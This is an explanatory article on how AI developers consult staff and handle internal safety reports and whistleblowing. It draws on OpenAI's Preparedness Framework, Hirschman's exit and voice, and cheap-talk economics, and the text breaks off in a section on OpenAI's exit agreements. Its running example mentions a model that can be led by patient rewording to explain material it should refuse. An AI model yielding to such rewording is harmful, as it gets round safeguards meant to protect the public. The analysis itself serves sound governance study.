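# Staff consultation and internal reporting of safety concerns at AI developers

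## What non-binding consultation is, and what it is for

Non-binding consultation means asking people for their view while remaining free to decide against it. A minister does this with an expert committee, and a company does it with a staff council or a survey. It matters at companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) because their employees often see a danger before outsiders can, but those who see it seldom have the authority to act on it.

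Suppose a researcher works at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. She has spent two weeks testing a model that the company plans to release in nine days. The model scores below the company's danger thresholds on the required tests. She still thinks it is unsafe, because she patiently reworded her requests until it explained things it should have refused to explain, and none of the required tests include this kind of rewording. She can tell people about her concern, but she cannot stop the release.

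### Who decides

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published rules on who advises on a model's release and who decides. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, staff compile test results and planned safeguards into reports for a Safety Advisory Group, which *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. The group can recommend release, request more evaluation, or find the safeguards too weak and propose better ones. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI (2025) announced in May 2024, oversees major model releases and can review decisions, and the board may reverse them. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach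 to the most serious risks.

This process has a clearer place for the researcher's test results than for her conviction that the tests miss something. Under the framework, any employee can raise concerns about violations of the policy or about its implementation, but a release that passed every required test may involve no violation. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is broader because it also covers concerns about "the safety or societal impact" of the company's technology. She could raise her worry under that policy, but someone else would still make the decision.

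### Advice without a vote

The alternative to consultation is co-determination, in which staff or their representatives hold votes or a veto. The two can look alike as long as everybody agrees. But if staff and leadership disagree and neither gives way, consultation lets leadership decide, whereas co-determination leads to a deadlock or a vote.

A power to delay falls somewhere between advice and a veto. If an advisory group could hold up a launch by withholding its opinion, it would have a temporary veto. OpenAI's framework explicitly rules this out. The Safety Advisory Group cannot "filibuster", and leadership can decide without its participation, so leadership is free to skip the advice as well as to reject it. A company could require its executives to seek advice but leave them free to reject it, for instance by obliging them to ask, wait a week and reply in writing. That would still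 be non-binding consultation, because the obligation covers the procedure and leaves the outcome open.

Leaders can learn from advice they are free to ignore, because staff know things that leaders don't, such as how a model responds when a user patiently rewords a request. Leaders may also want to know how widely staff share a belief, since one worried researcher calls for a different reaction than forty do. A written warning creates a record, so an executive who has received one cannot later plead ignorance and has a reason to read it properly at the time.

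Leaders may also consult staff in the hope that they will accept a decision more readily if asked about it first. An executive who wants only that can hold the consultation with the decision already made. Because this may look the same from the outside as consultation meant to inform a decision, the existence of a channel is poor evidence that leaders want to learn from it.

It is reasonable to consult employees without giving them a vote. Somebody has to answer for the decision, and an employee who sees one part of the system closely may misjudge the rest of it. If every worried employee held a veto, the most easily alarmed person in the company could block a release. But the people who are free to ignore advice may also have the strongest motives to do so, such as meeting a launch date or responding to a competitor's announcement.

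### Speaking up, keeping quiet and reporting

Voice means telling someone inside the organisation about a problem in the hope of changing it. Unlike consultation, which starts when leadership asks, voice may start with the employee. Most of it needs no formal procedure. For example, a researcher might tell her manager over lunch that the model worries her.

Silence means withholding a concern. People with no concerns also file no reports, so a lack of reports does not show whether staff are silent in this sense. If a company receives no safety reports in a year, its model may be safe, or its staff may be afraid to report their concerns.

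Whistleblowing is narrower than voice. Internal whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger through a channel inside the organisation but outside the normal line of management, such as a compliance office or a board member. External whistleblowing means reporting it to a regulator, legislator, journalist or other outsider. The definition includes danger as well as wrongdoing because a dangerous act may break no rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without violating any existing law.

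Retaliation is any harm done to a person because they raised a concern. Dismissal is the clearest example. Leaving someone out of the next interesting project for that reason also counts, but the reason is much harder to establish because managers often leave people out of projects for ordinary reasons.

Companies often promise to protect staff who report concerns from retaliation by hiding their identity, through either anonymity or confidentiality. A report is anonymous if nobody can link it to a person, and confidential if somebody can but promises not to reveal who it is. OpenAI offers ways to raise concerns anonymously and separately promises confidentiality by undertaking to involve only people "with a legitimate need to know". American aviation also relies on confidential safety reports, which NASA collects on behalf of the aviation regulator, as Bommasani and colleagues describe.

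With a confidential report, an investigator can ask the reporter for details, such as which prompts she used. But she has to trust the investigator to keep her identity secret, even after a reorganisation. Anonymity removes the need for that trust, but makes follow-up difficult unless the system can pass messages back to the reporter. Even if the form promises anonymity and nobody breaks that promise, a report is not anonymous when only two people in the company ran the test it describes.

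### Four kinds of channel

Staff at an AI developer can reach leadership through four main kinds of channel, apart from ordinary conversation with a manager.

- An advisory body is a standing group whose members review questions and make recommendations.
- In a staff survey, the company puts the same questions to many employees and gives leadership a tally of the answers.
- Through a reporting line, an individual employee takes a specific concern to someone whose job is to look into it.
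- In a collective letter, several employees set out a shared position and sign it together, usually without an invitation, as current and former staff of frontier developers did publicly in the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter.

Strictly speaking, only the advisory body and the survey are consultation, because in those leadership asks staff for their views. Staff use reporting lines and letters to speak up without being asked. We should study all four together because they share the same weakness of leaving leadership free to do nothing.

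### Leaving as an alternative to speaking

An employee who dislikes what the company is doing can also quit. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, gives the standard account of this choice. Members of an organisation in decline can leave it (exit) or try to improve it by complaining, arguing or proposing changes (voice). Hirschman's use of "voice" is broader than the workplace term and includes even violent protest. He later wrote that he had wanted to convince economists that voice, a political concept, could complement exit and occasionally supersede it.

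Voice has the clear advantage of coming with reasons. Leadership can learn from an argument that the required tests leave out patient rewording, but learns from a resignation only that someone was unhappy. Exit also removes voice, because people who have left can no longer raise concerns internally. In Hirschman's example of a declining publicly funded school, the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools. The school loses the people who could have pointed out what had gone wrong, and its funding gives it little incentive to find out. The same could happen at an AI developer. If the most worried researchers resign first, the next year's staff survey will show less concern even though the model is no safer.

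This suggests that more exit means less voice, but the possibility of exit can also strengthen voice. Leadership has more reason to listen to someone who could plausibly leave and whose departure would hurt. Both conditions have to hold, as they do for a researcher with rare skills and two outside offers. A contractor whom the company can replace in a week could leave just as easily, but the company wouldn't change a launch date to keep him. The rules of a non-binding channel give staff no power over the decision, but their ability to leave may give them some.

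In Hirschman's scheme, loyalty is the attachment that keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment. It gives voice time to work, and loyal members are especially motivated to speak up when they expect to be heard. A researcher with two outside offers may take one, but if she cares about the company, she is more likely to stay and argue, knowing she could still leave.

Critics have objected that loyalty can also produce silence. This objection is especially strong in employment, where managers have authority over the people who complain and may take a complaint as disloyalty. A loyal employee who knows this may keep quiet so that her manager still sees her as loyal. Hirschman himself later gave up the general rule that protest falls as departures rise. In 1993 he acknowledged that in East Germany in 1989 mass departures had set off protest among those who wanted to stay.

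*Taking Voice Seriously*, which revisits Hirschman's work half a century later, argues that political scientists have absorbed his lesson about exit so thoroughly that they now neglect voice, the more direct way for citizens to influence a state. Observers of AI developers could easily make the same mistake, because a resignation is visible from outside the company and an objection in an internal meeting usually is not.

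### Three questions to ask of any channel

It helps to split the vague question of whether a channel "works" into three: do people speak, does their message reach the decision-makers, and do the decision-makers respond?

People speak if those who have a concern state it about as strongly as they hold it. A researcher who believes a release is reckless but writes that she has "a few open questions" has barely done so. The message reaches those who decide if it arrives with its content intact and early enough to affect the decision. A warning that the chief executive reads the morning after the release has not reached her in this sense.

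Leadership can respond to a warning without following it. An executive who reads the warning and decides to release anyway has still responded if she explains which part of the evidence she found weak. Crediting a staff survey for a delay already planned for commercial reasons does not count as a response. A staff message influences the decision if leadership would have decided differently had the message been different. This is hard for staff to tell, though they can see some of the relevant evidence. At OpenAI, for example, employees may request a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information, and can compare the recommendation with what leadership did.

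A channel can pass any one of these tests and fail the other two. Three invented companies show how.

At one company, forty engineers use an anonymous comment form to say bluntly that the next release should wait. An analyst in the personnel department condenses their comments into a line about "appetite for more clarity on timelines". The executives see only that line, so nobody responds to what the engineers said.

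Another company holds a weekly open meeting with the chief executive, who makes the decisions and hears anything said there immediately. But every employee's manager attends too, and the people with serious doubts say nothing. Once, a junior engineer mentions a mild version of the problem. The chief executive thanks him and moves to the next item.

Under the last company's rule, any safety concern that reaches the chief executive pauses the launch for ten days and gets a written answer. She has followed the rule both times it applied, and once she changed the plan. But few employees file concerns, because everyone would soon work out who had paused the launch. Team leads intercept most of the concerns that are filed and settle them quietly before they reach her.

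Losses at the three stages compound. If half of the people with a concern voice it, half of those messages arrive intact, and half of the messages that arrive get a response, then only one concern in eight gets a response. Repair is harder than this calculation suggests, because changing one stage can affect the others. At the company with the ten-day pause, the other two stages fail partly because the response is so strong. A filed concern delays everybody by ten days, so filing one makes a person unpopular and gives team leads a motive to intervene. Dropping the pause would make filing safer, but it would also give employees less reason to file.

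## Can advice that may be ignored carry information?

A sceptic might argue that leadership learns nothing from a non-binding advisory body or staff survey. On this view, advisers who have no power over a decision gain little by speaking up and may lose something, such as a promotion, so they keep quiet or tell leadership what it wants to hear.

In economists' models, advice can carry information even when the listener is free to ignore it, as long as the adviser and the listener want similar enough things. But the information is easy to lose, and it can be lost even when no one is cowardly or acting in bad faith.

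### What a powerless adviser gains by speaking

Advisers usually care what is decided. A researcher who thinks a model is unsafe gets something she wants if her report persuades the chief executive to postpone the launch by a month, even though she has no vote. But he may discount whatever she tells him because he knows she favours caution.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much an adviser can convey when the listener is free to ignore the advice. It studies what economists now call cheap talk, meaning messages that the adviser loses nothing by sending, that the listener cannot verify, and that do not bind the listener.

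In the standard example, t stands for the right amount of caution and lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Say 0 is an immediate release and 1 is a delay of a hundred days. Only the adviser knows t. She sends the chief executive a message, and he chooses a delay y. His loss is (y − t)², so he wants the delay to equal t. Her loss is (y − t − b)², where b is her bias. If b is 0.1, she always wants a delay ten days longer than he would choose if he knew t. He knows her bias, and both agree that worse evidence calls for a longer delay.

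Complete honesty cannot last here. If the chief executive believed every number, an adviser who knew that fifty days were right but wanted sixty would say sixty and get them. He would learn to subtract ten, so she would start adding twenty, and soon he could learn nothing from her numbers.

She can still say something vaguer and be believed. Suppose she says only "low" or "high", depending on whether t is below or above some cut c. After "low", the chief executive knows that t lies between 0 and c, and his best choice is the midpoint, c/2. After "high", it is (1 + c)/2. For her to use the two words honestly, she must be indifferent between them when t is exactly c. At that point she wants a delay of c + b, so c + b has to lie halfway between his two choices:

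c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = c/2 + 1/4

This gives c = 1/2 − 2b, which a game theory lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare derives in the same way. With a bias of 0.1, the cut falls at 0.3. The chief executive delays by fifteen days after "low" and by sixty-five after "high". An adviser who knows that thirty days are right wants forty, which is halfway between the two, so she is indifferent between saying "low" and "high". She prefers "low" if the right delay is shorter and "high" if it is longer, so she has no reason to lie, even though she is biased and he is free to ignore her.

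Without any message, he would choose fifty days, with an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. With a one-word message, his expected loss is 37/1200, or about 0.031, as Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) calculate for the same bias in *Noisy talk*. The adviser's expected loss also falls, from about 0.093 to 0.041. So even a powerless adviser gains considerably by speaking, at least when her bias is this small.

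"Low" narrows the right delay to a range of thirty days, while "high" narrows it only to a range of seventy. A known worrier therefore conveys more information when she reassures than when she raises an alarm.

### Where cheap talk stops working

The adviser's bias, b, limits how many different messages she can use, and talk fails altogether when she has only one. Each message covers an interval of t, and at the border between two neighbouring intervals she must again be indifferent between their messages. Because she leans towards caution, each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it. With a bias of 0.1, she can use two messages, covering intervals of length 0.3 and 0.7. She cannot use three, because three intervals growing by 0.4 each time would not fit between 0 and 1. With a bias of 0.01, she could use seven.

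Once the bias reaches 0.25, the second interval would have to be longer than the whole range. No second message can exist, so the adviser's report gives the chief executive no information. An adviser with this bias who sees no danger at all wants a delay of twenty-five days. If she reports no danger and he believes her, he releases at once. If she leaves him uninformed, he picks fifty days. Both outcomes miss her preferred delay by twenty-five days, so even in the safest case she no longer has a reason to tell him the truth. With a slightly larger bias, she would prefer to leave him uninformed.

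Crawford and Sobel's more general result is that communication becomes more informative as the two parties' preferences move closer together, provided that they settle on the most informative way of talking. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem survived.)

Every cheap-talk model has what economists call a babbling equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the chief executive ignores all advice, so the adviser has no reason to choose her words carefully, and he is therefore right to ignore them. This can happen even if their interests are nearly identical. An advisory council may therefore be useless simply because everybody expects it to be.

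The limit of 0.25 applies to one adviser who sends one message that always arrives intact. Blume and colleagues show that if random errors sometimes garble messages, informative communication is possible for any bias below 0.5. A chief executive who knows that "low" may be an error responds to it with a slightly longer delay. This is closer to what the cautious adviser wants, so she is more willing to say "low" when it is true. The gain can be small, though. In their example, with a bias of 0.1 and an error in one message out of 126, his expected loss falls only from 37/1200 to 36/1200.

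Adding a second adviser is more practical. Lu (2017) studied a version of the model with several advisers and found it desirable to consult people whose biases are small and opposite. For the launch of an AI system, these might be a safety researcher who wants slightly more delay than the chief executive and a product manager who wants slightly less. Even with advisers like these, some information stays hidden.

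### Votes that only advise

A staff survey collects many opinions, but their number may not make up for each person's bias. Levit and Malenko (2011) give a reason for doubt in *Nonbinding Voting for Shareholder Proposals*, which models shareholder votes on proposals that management may reject even with majority support. When managers and shareholders have different interests, such a vote generally fails to convey what shareholders think, whereas a binding vote always conveys some information.

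A vote can stop carrying information when the decision-maker is free to ignore it, which seems odd. In an invented example, a company has nine safety staff, each of whom has run a separate test and come away either worried or reassured. All nine would want to delay the launch if at least five of them were worried. The chief executive is keener to launch and would want a delay only if at least seven were. The staff vote on whether to delay, and he reads the tally.

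An employee whose own test reassured her will still vote for delay if she expects her colleagues to vote honestly. Her vote changes the decision only if exactly six of the other eight vote for delay, and if six colleagues are worried, she wants a delay too, whatever her own test showed. Her colleagues reason the same way, so the vote is nine to nil for delay no matter what the tests found, and the chief executive learns to disregard it.

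Suppose instead that five votes were binding. Her vote would matter only if exactly four colleagues were worried. In that case, her own test result would determine which outcome she preferred, so she would vote honestly.

Few employees calculate like this, but it is common enough to think, more crudely, that management will listen only if everybody objects, and to object for that reason. Staff who think this way treat a survey as a petition, and leadership then reads the results the same way.

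The result changes if an outsider can discipline management. For shareholders, this outsider is an activist investor who can launch a proxy fight, a campaign to win other shareholders' votes and replace directors. Levit and Malenko find that the vote becomes more informative only if the activist's interests conflict substantially with the shareholders', although one would expect an activist who shares their interests to be the most helpful.

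The example of the nine safety staff may help explain this. Suppose a regulator could force a delay, but only through an expensive legal fight. If she judged the danger as the staff do, the expense might deter her from acting unless seven of them voted for delay. The staff would then exaggerate to her just as they do to the chief executive. A regulator who was more eager for delay than the staff might act on five votes despite the expense. The staff would then vote honestly, because exaggerating could cause a delay they consider unjustified. Staff may therefore give more candid internal advice when they find an outside critic somewhat alarmist than when they agree with the critic completely.

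In a summary of *Non-binding Voting for Shareholder Proposals* that appeared before the paper, Levit and Malenko (2010) report that a non-binding vote sometimes conveys shareholders' expectations better than a binding one, so shareholders might choose it even if they could have a binding vote. No model can establish how managers respond to real shareholder votes.

### When speaking has a price

The argument so far has assumed that advisers lose nothing by speaking. The sceptic replies that employees do, and studies of retaliation support this. But economists usually conclude that speech is informative when the speaker loses something by it. In their signalling models, an act with a personal downside is believable because not everyone would find it worthwhile.

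Suppose ten employees have a mild worry about a launch and two have a serious one. If reporting a worry has no downside for them, the chief executive may receive twelve reports that all sound alike. If reporting loses them some goodwill with their managers, perhaps only the two with serious worries will report, and the chief executive will have more reason to read what they send.

The personal risk of speaking up makes a warning informative only if the people who take that risk are the ones with the most serious concerns. They may instead be the ones with the least to lose. A senior researcher with two outside offers can annoy her manager over a minor doubt, while a contractor on a visa may keep a major one to himself. In that case, who speaks up depends on job security, and leadership learns little about the danger.

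Advice is easier to believe when others can check the evidence for it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of direct communication into two groups: cheap talk, in which people can lie freely, and communication of verifiable information, which people can withhold but cannot lie about. A researcher who hands over the exact prompts that got past the model's refusals is providing verifiable information. Anyone can rerun the prompts, so her known preference for caution no longer matters. Her broader judgement that the required tests miss a whole class of attacks is harder to verify, so it still depends on others trusting her.

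### Flattery without flatterers

The sceptic expects advisers either to fall silent or to flatter. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows that rewarding good work can produce flattery. A manager wants an employee to put effort into estimating something, such as how often a model gives dangerous answers, and she has a rough estimate of her own. As the Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* explains, if nobody will ever find out the true figure, she can judge the employee's work only by how close his estimate comes to hers. He then has a reason to guess her estimate and move his own towards it. If his tests point to 8% and he suspects that she expects 2%, he will report something lower than 8%.

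Safety warnings fit this model uncomfortably well, because companies often never learn whether a warning was right. A company that cancels a release does not find out what would have happened, and an uneventful release does not prove that the warning was wrong.

In Prendergast's model, firms can protect honesty by giving up incentive pay, but employees then put in less effort. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, similarly expect firms to tie pay less closely to performance and to hand out rewards by bureaucratic rules. Prendergast's model also implies a precaution that sacrifices less. A manager who wants an honest estimate should keep her own to herself until she has the employee's, because he can only conform to an opinion he can guess.

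Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, argues that reputation can distort advice even if the adviser wants exactly what the decision-maker wants. In his model, the decision-maker does not know whether the adviser is impartial and shares the decision-maker's aims, or is biased and always pushes in the same direction. In an AI company, the biased adviser might be someone who wants to delay every release whatever the tests show.

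A numerical example shows the trap. Suppose the chief executive thinks his adviser is equally likely to be impartial or biased, and that her tests are right three times out of four. An impartial adviser reports what she finds, and a biased one always warns. If she warns him and the model turns out to be dangerous, then by Bayes' rule he should lower his estimate of the chance that she is impartial from 50% to 43%. If she warns him and the model turns out to be safe, he should lower it to 20%. If she reassures him, he should raise it to 100%, even if the model then proves dangerous, because a biased adviser would never have reassured him.

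So a warning damages the adviser's reputation even when she is right. If she expects to advise on many later releases, she may suppress a true warning today so that she will be believed about the next ones. Wanting to be useful later is enough to make her do this, even if she has no selfish motive. Morris proves that if the later decisions matter enough compared with the present one, the adviser conveys no information about the present one.

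The loss is certain only when the current decision is fairly unimportant compared with what is at stake later. An impartial adviser who thinks a particular release could be disastrous should speak, and in the model she does. But Morris's analysis also covers advisers who guard their reputation for other reasons, such as promotion, which may matter more to them than any single release.

Whether advisers overstate or understate a risk depends on which bias leadership suspects. A product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date looks biased when he reassures leadership, so he may exaggerate small problems to seem impartial. If leadership also suspects the safety team of alarmism, the chief executive could hear too little concern from the safety team and too much from the product team.

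Morris points out that concern for reputation also restrains biased advisers, who sometimes give honest advice to seem impartial, and lets the decision-maker learn whom to trust. An anonymous channel would lose both benefits. It would free impartial researchers to warn, but also colleagues who warn about everything.

Morris acknowledges that his result can fail if advisers can prove what they saw, or if they value telling the truth for its own sake. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Horner and Onuchic describe a setting in which reputation and honesty coexist. A judge must choose between a real expert and a quack, both of whom want to be chosen. The judge favours the more extreme of the two opinions, which keeps the expert honest rather than tempting her to exaggerate. Whether a wish to look good corrupts advice therefore depends on what the listener takes as a sign of quality.

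### What leadership can infer from silence

An advisory body can inform leadership even if most advisers keep quiet. If leadership knows how often advisers speak up when they have something to say, it can learn from their silence too.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious flaw. Ten employees work on it, and if the flaw exists, each has a 50% chance of noticing it. Nobody raises false alarms, so a single warning would prove the flaw exists. If no warning comes, Bayes' rule puts the chance of a flaw at 0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9), where q is the chance that all ten would stay silent despite a flaw.

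If those who notice the flaw speak half the time, each employee has a 25% chance of both noticing and speaking. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.75 to the tenth power, or about 5.6%, and their silence lowers the risk from 10% to about 0.6%. If those who notice speak only 5% of the time, all ten stay silent in about 78% of cases, and the same lack of reports to the chief executive lowers the risk only to about 7.9%.

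He probably does not know which of these companies he runs. If he thinks the two speaking rates are equally likely, he should estimate the risk at about 4.4%, roughly halfway between the risks in the two cases.

The calculation also assumes that employees decide independently whether to speak, but colleagues seldom do. They share a manager, hear the same rumours and remember the same person who got into trouble. Suppose the mood in the team is good half the time, when everyone who notices a flaw reports it, and bad the rest of the time, when nobody does. Each employee still speaks half the time, but the risk after silence is now about 5.3% instead of 0.6%, because a bad mood silences all ten at once.

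| If a flaw exists | Chance that nobody speaks | Risk after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who notices speaks | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Half of those who notice speak, independently | 5.6% | 0.6% |
| All who notice speak, or none do, with equal chance | 50% | 5.3% |
| 5% of those who notice speak, independently | 78% | 7.9% |

Adding staff would hardly help the team with the shared mood. If a hundred people worked on the model, the risk after silence would still be about 5.3%. Shared blind spots have the same effect. If all ten employees rely on one test, so they all catch the flaw or all miss it, the risk after silence is again about 5.3%, even if each then decides independently whether to speak.

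Whether employees notice a flaw also depends partly on whether they choose to look for it. Pei's *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2015) extends Crawford and Sobel's model by having the adviser first decide what to find out, which takes effort. A researcher who expects leadership to ignore her has little reason to spend a weekend rewording prompts. If this lowers each person's chance of noticing the flaw from 50% to 10%, and those who notice still speak half the time, silence lowers the estimated probability of a flaw only to about 6.2%. Promising to protect a researcher who hasn't looked would not produce a warning, because she has found nothing to report.

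A company can estimate how often its staff report the flaws they notice by looking at flaws that came to light in some other way. For each one, it can ask who had already noticed it and how many of them told anyone. If eight people had noticed and one had spoken up, leadership should not be much reassured when nobody raises a concern at the next launch review. Even this estimate will probably be too high, because people who kept quiet about a flaw have a good reason to say they never saw it.

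## How career stakes and fear of retaliation change what people report

If eight employees noticed a flaw and only one reported it, the other seven may have feared retaliation or thought that leadership would ignore them. These two reasons need different remedies. Protecting employees' jobs does little to persuade those who expect to be ignored, and employees who fear that their manager will cut their bonus will get little reassurance from a chief executive who answers every message.

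### How fear and futility combine

Suppose a researcher reports a concern only if the chance that her report changes the decision, multiplied by what that change is worth to her, is larger than the chance of retaliation multiplied by what she would lose. Say she would pay $200,000 to prevent a release she thinks is dangerous, and would lose $500,000 in shares if her employer retaliated. If she thinks her report has a 10% chance of stopping the release, reporting is worth $20,000 to her, so she reports the concern only if she thinks the risk of retaliation is below 4%. If she thinks the chance of stopping the release is 1%, that threshold falls to 0.4%.

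Fear of retaliation is more likely to silence an employee who expects leadership to ignore her, because many employees would take a risk only for a report that might matter. Few people consciously make this calculation, and some report out of duty even when they expect to fail.

A frightened employee may still report a concern but understate it. An employee who expects leadership to ignore her gains little from understating it, so she is more likely to say nothing, resign or go to a journalist.

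The management scholar Amy Edmondson popularized the term "psychological safety", which means a team's shared belief that its members can ask questions, admit mistakes and disagree without anyone humiliating or punishing them. The concept covers fear of everyday embarrassment as well as fear of dismissal, and psychological safety can vary between teams in the same company. Members of a team that has it may talk freely with each other but still keep a concern from leadership because they see no use in raising it.

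Surveys suggest that fear of retaliation is common but only partly explains why people stay silent. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, summarises a 2011 survey in which 45% of American workers had observed wrongdoing and 65% of those had reported it. Among those who kept quiet, 46% gave fear of retaliation as a reason. The others may have had different reasons, such as loyalty, doubt about what they had seen or a belief that reporting would change nothing. Of those who reported, 22% said they had suffered retaliation.

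Weil, Costa and Schneider found much lower reporting rates when they surveyed retail and food service workers about violations of their own rights, such as unpaid overtime. Only 26.5% of the workers affected complained, mostly to management, and 1.4% went to a government agency. The researchers attribute the gap to fear of retaliation. They also found that unionised workers complained to the government at eight times the rate of non-unionised workers. A union can defend a worker and make her complaint harder to ignore, so unionised workers may be less afraid to complain, less likely to think complaining is futile, or both.

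Workers also learn from what happens to others. *Anticipatory Retaliation, Threats, and the Silencing of the Brown Collar Workforce* cites interviews with three hundred workers, most of whom felt uncomfortable asking their employers about problems with safety, discrimination or wages. Almost all of those who had seen an employer retaliate felt this way. Some of them may simply have had worse employers, but an employee who sees a colleague punished for complaining has good reason to expect the same.

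### What happens to people who report

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. According to a 2009 draft of the paper, employees exposed 17% of the frauds that companies' own governance did not uncover, a larger share than journalists, regulators or auditors.

In 82% of the cases with an identified employee whistleblower, that person alleged dismissal, resignation under duress or significantly altered duties, according to an earlier version of the study quoted by the consulting firm Fulcrum Inquiry (2007). The study's evidence on auditors does not rely on such allegations. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client around the time they revealed it, compared with about 15% of auditors of fraudulent companies who had not exposed the fraud.

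Even accurate figures of this kind would probably understate the danger for the average employee. According to the 2009 draft, they cover only people who spoke up, presumably because those people expected to gain more than they lost. Employees with the most to lose kept quiet, so the harm they would have suffered by speaking can't be counted.

*How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, a larger study by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, followed up to 1,168 people who had sued under the False Claims Act, an American law that lets private individuals sue companies for defrauding the government. According to their lawsuits, employers fired the whistleblower in more than a third of cases and harassed them in about 16%. Only 21% of cases involved no retaliation. In these accounts, companies also typically ignored the issue and opened an internal investigation in only 6% of cases, which gives employees reason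 to think that reporting is futile.

People who sue their employers have unusually bad experiences and a motive to describe them as retaliation. The researchers therefore also checked public records and compared the whistleblowers with similar colleagues at the same companies. The whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3% to 8.6% lower over the following ten years, although this estimate appears to be based on the median income of their neighbourhoods. Rank-and-file employees bore most of the losses, while middle and senior managers lost little. If AI developers are similar, a researcher who reports a worrying test result risks more than her director would by reporting the same result.

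Employees seem to have some idea of how their company will react. An early version of *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019), another study of False Claims Act suits, found that whistleblowers had reported internally first in only half of the cases. They were less likely to do so at companies with weak governance, which were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. A lack of internal reports is therefore less reassuring at a poorly governed company than at a well-governed one.

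### When losing a job costs less

These studies do not establish that fear causes silence, because companies that retaliate may differ from others in many ways. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2020) comes closer by examining large increases in unemployment benefits. When benefits are higher, workers lose less income if they are dismissed, but they have no new hazards to complain about. If complaints rise when benefits do, fear of losing their jobs was probably keeping some workers from complaining.

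Complaints to the workplace safety regulator rose, as did the violations and penalties that followed, which suggests that many of the extra complaints had merit. The effect was concentrated in companies with poor employee relations, weak internal controls and weak monitoring, where retaliation is more likely. According to a seminar abstract of the study, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, a law that completely protected whistleblowers from losing their jobs would raise complaints by an estimated 36.9%. This estimate extrapolates from higher benefits to a degree of protection the researchers did not observe.

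Protection from retaliation can also make workplaces safer. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, studied American states that barred employers from firing workers for whistleblowing or claiming injury compensation. Injuries fell substantially, and these protections explain 14% of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994.

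These effects may not be the same size at AI developers. The workers in Heese and Pérez-Cavazos's study complained to a regulator that could impose penalties. Someone who reports internally has no such assurance of a response, so protecting their job may increase reporting less. Unemployment benefits are also small compared with the shares a researcher at a frontier developer may hold.

### Do shares buy silence?

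Many companies pay staff partly in stock options, which let them buy shares later at a fixed price and gain value if the share price rises. An employee who exposes a problem may lower the share price and therefore her own pay. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, asked whether companies that misreport their finances benefit from this disincentive. According to Columbia Business School (2016), where Rajgopal teaches, they compared 663 companies that faced shareholder lawsuits over alleged misreporting between 1996 and 2011 with companies that had no alleged violation.

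While misreporting, the companies gave ordinary employees more stock options than in other years, and more than the control group gave. Those that granted more also had fewer whistleblowers. During the misreporting, staff options averaged 1.37% of all shares at companies where an employee blew the whistle and 2.44% at companies where nobody did. The study concludes that the grants are consistent with management trying to discourage whistleblowing.

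In a published discussion of the study, Sloan called this evidence "largely circumstantial" and wanted further research to rule out other explanations. For example, a company in financial trouble may pay staff in options because it is short of cash, or its shares may be overvalued, which makes options a cheap way to pay. Either could explain large grants at misreporting companies without any plan to buy silence. But options can discourage reporting whatever the reason for granting them, so an AI developer that grants shares only to attract good researchers may still make those researchers less likely to report concerns.

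Shares can also give staff a reason to speak up, because a disaster would lower the shares' value. Suppose an employee holds $1 million in shares and has found a flaw that she thinks has a 2% chance of causing a disaster that wipes out 80% of their value. Reporting the flaw would delay the launch and lower their value by 3%. She would expect to lose $16,000 by staying silent and $30,000 by reporting, so her shares give her a reason to keep quiet. If she thought the chance of disaster was above 3.75%, they would give her a reason to report.

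This incentive disappears if she can sell her shares before the disaster. It also applies only to harm that would hurt the company. If a model helped a criminal injure strangers and nobody traced the crime back to the developer, the shares would keep their value. She also has more reason to warn the chief executive than a newspaper, because fixing the problem quietly protects the share price better than publicity does. Shares may therefore encourage employees to report some dangers internally while discouraging them from reporting the same dangers externally.

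*How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* notes that owners should want to stop fraud before it gets out of control, but that earlier research linked options and unrestricted stock, which the owner is free to sell, to less whistleblowing. The 2009 draft by Dyck and colleagues also found no significant evidence that having a financial stake in a company made people more likely to expose fraud there, even when it counted employees with large option holdings as having a stake. However, "large" meant an average of more than $6,699 per employee, so the result is weak evidence about people with millions at stake.

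### OpenAI's exit agreements

At many leading AI developers, shares make up a large part of pay, but employees cannot sell them on a stock exchange. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that staff often depend on tender offers, which are sales the company organises and controls. An employee may hold shares worth millions on paper and still need the company's cooperation to sell them. A stock market listing would weaken this control once staff were free to sell, but until then it would give them a strong reason not to upset anyone.

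Dismissed employees can lose their unvested shares, which they earn only by staying. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and that those dismissed could lose lucrative future payouts. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI staff could also lose vested shares, which they had already earned.

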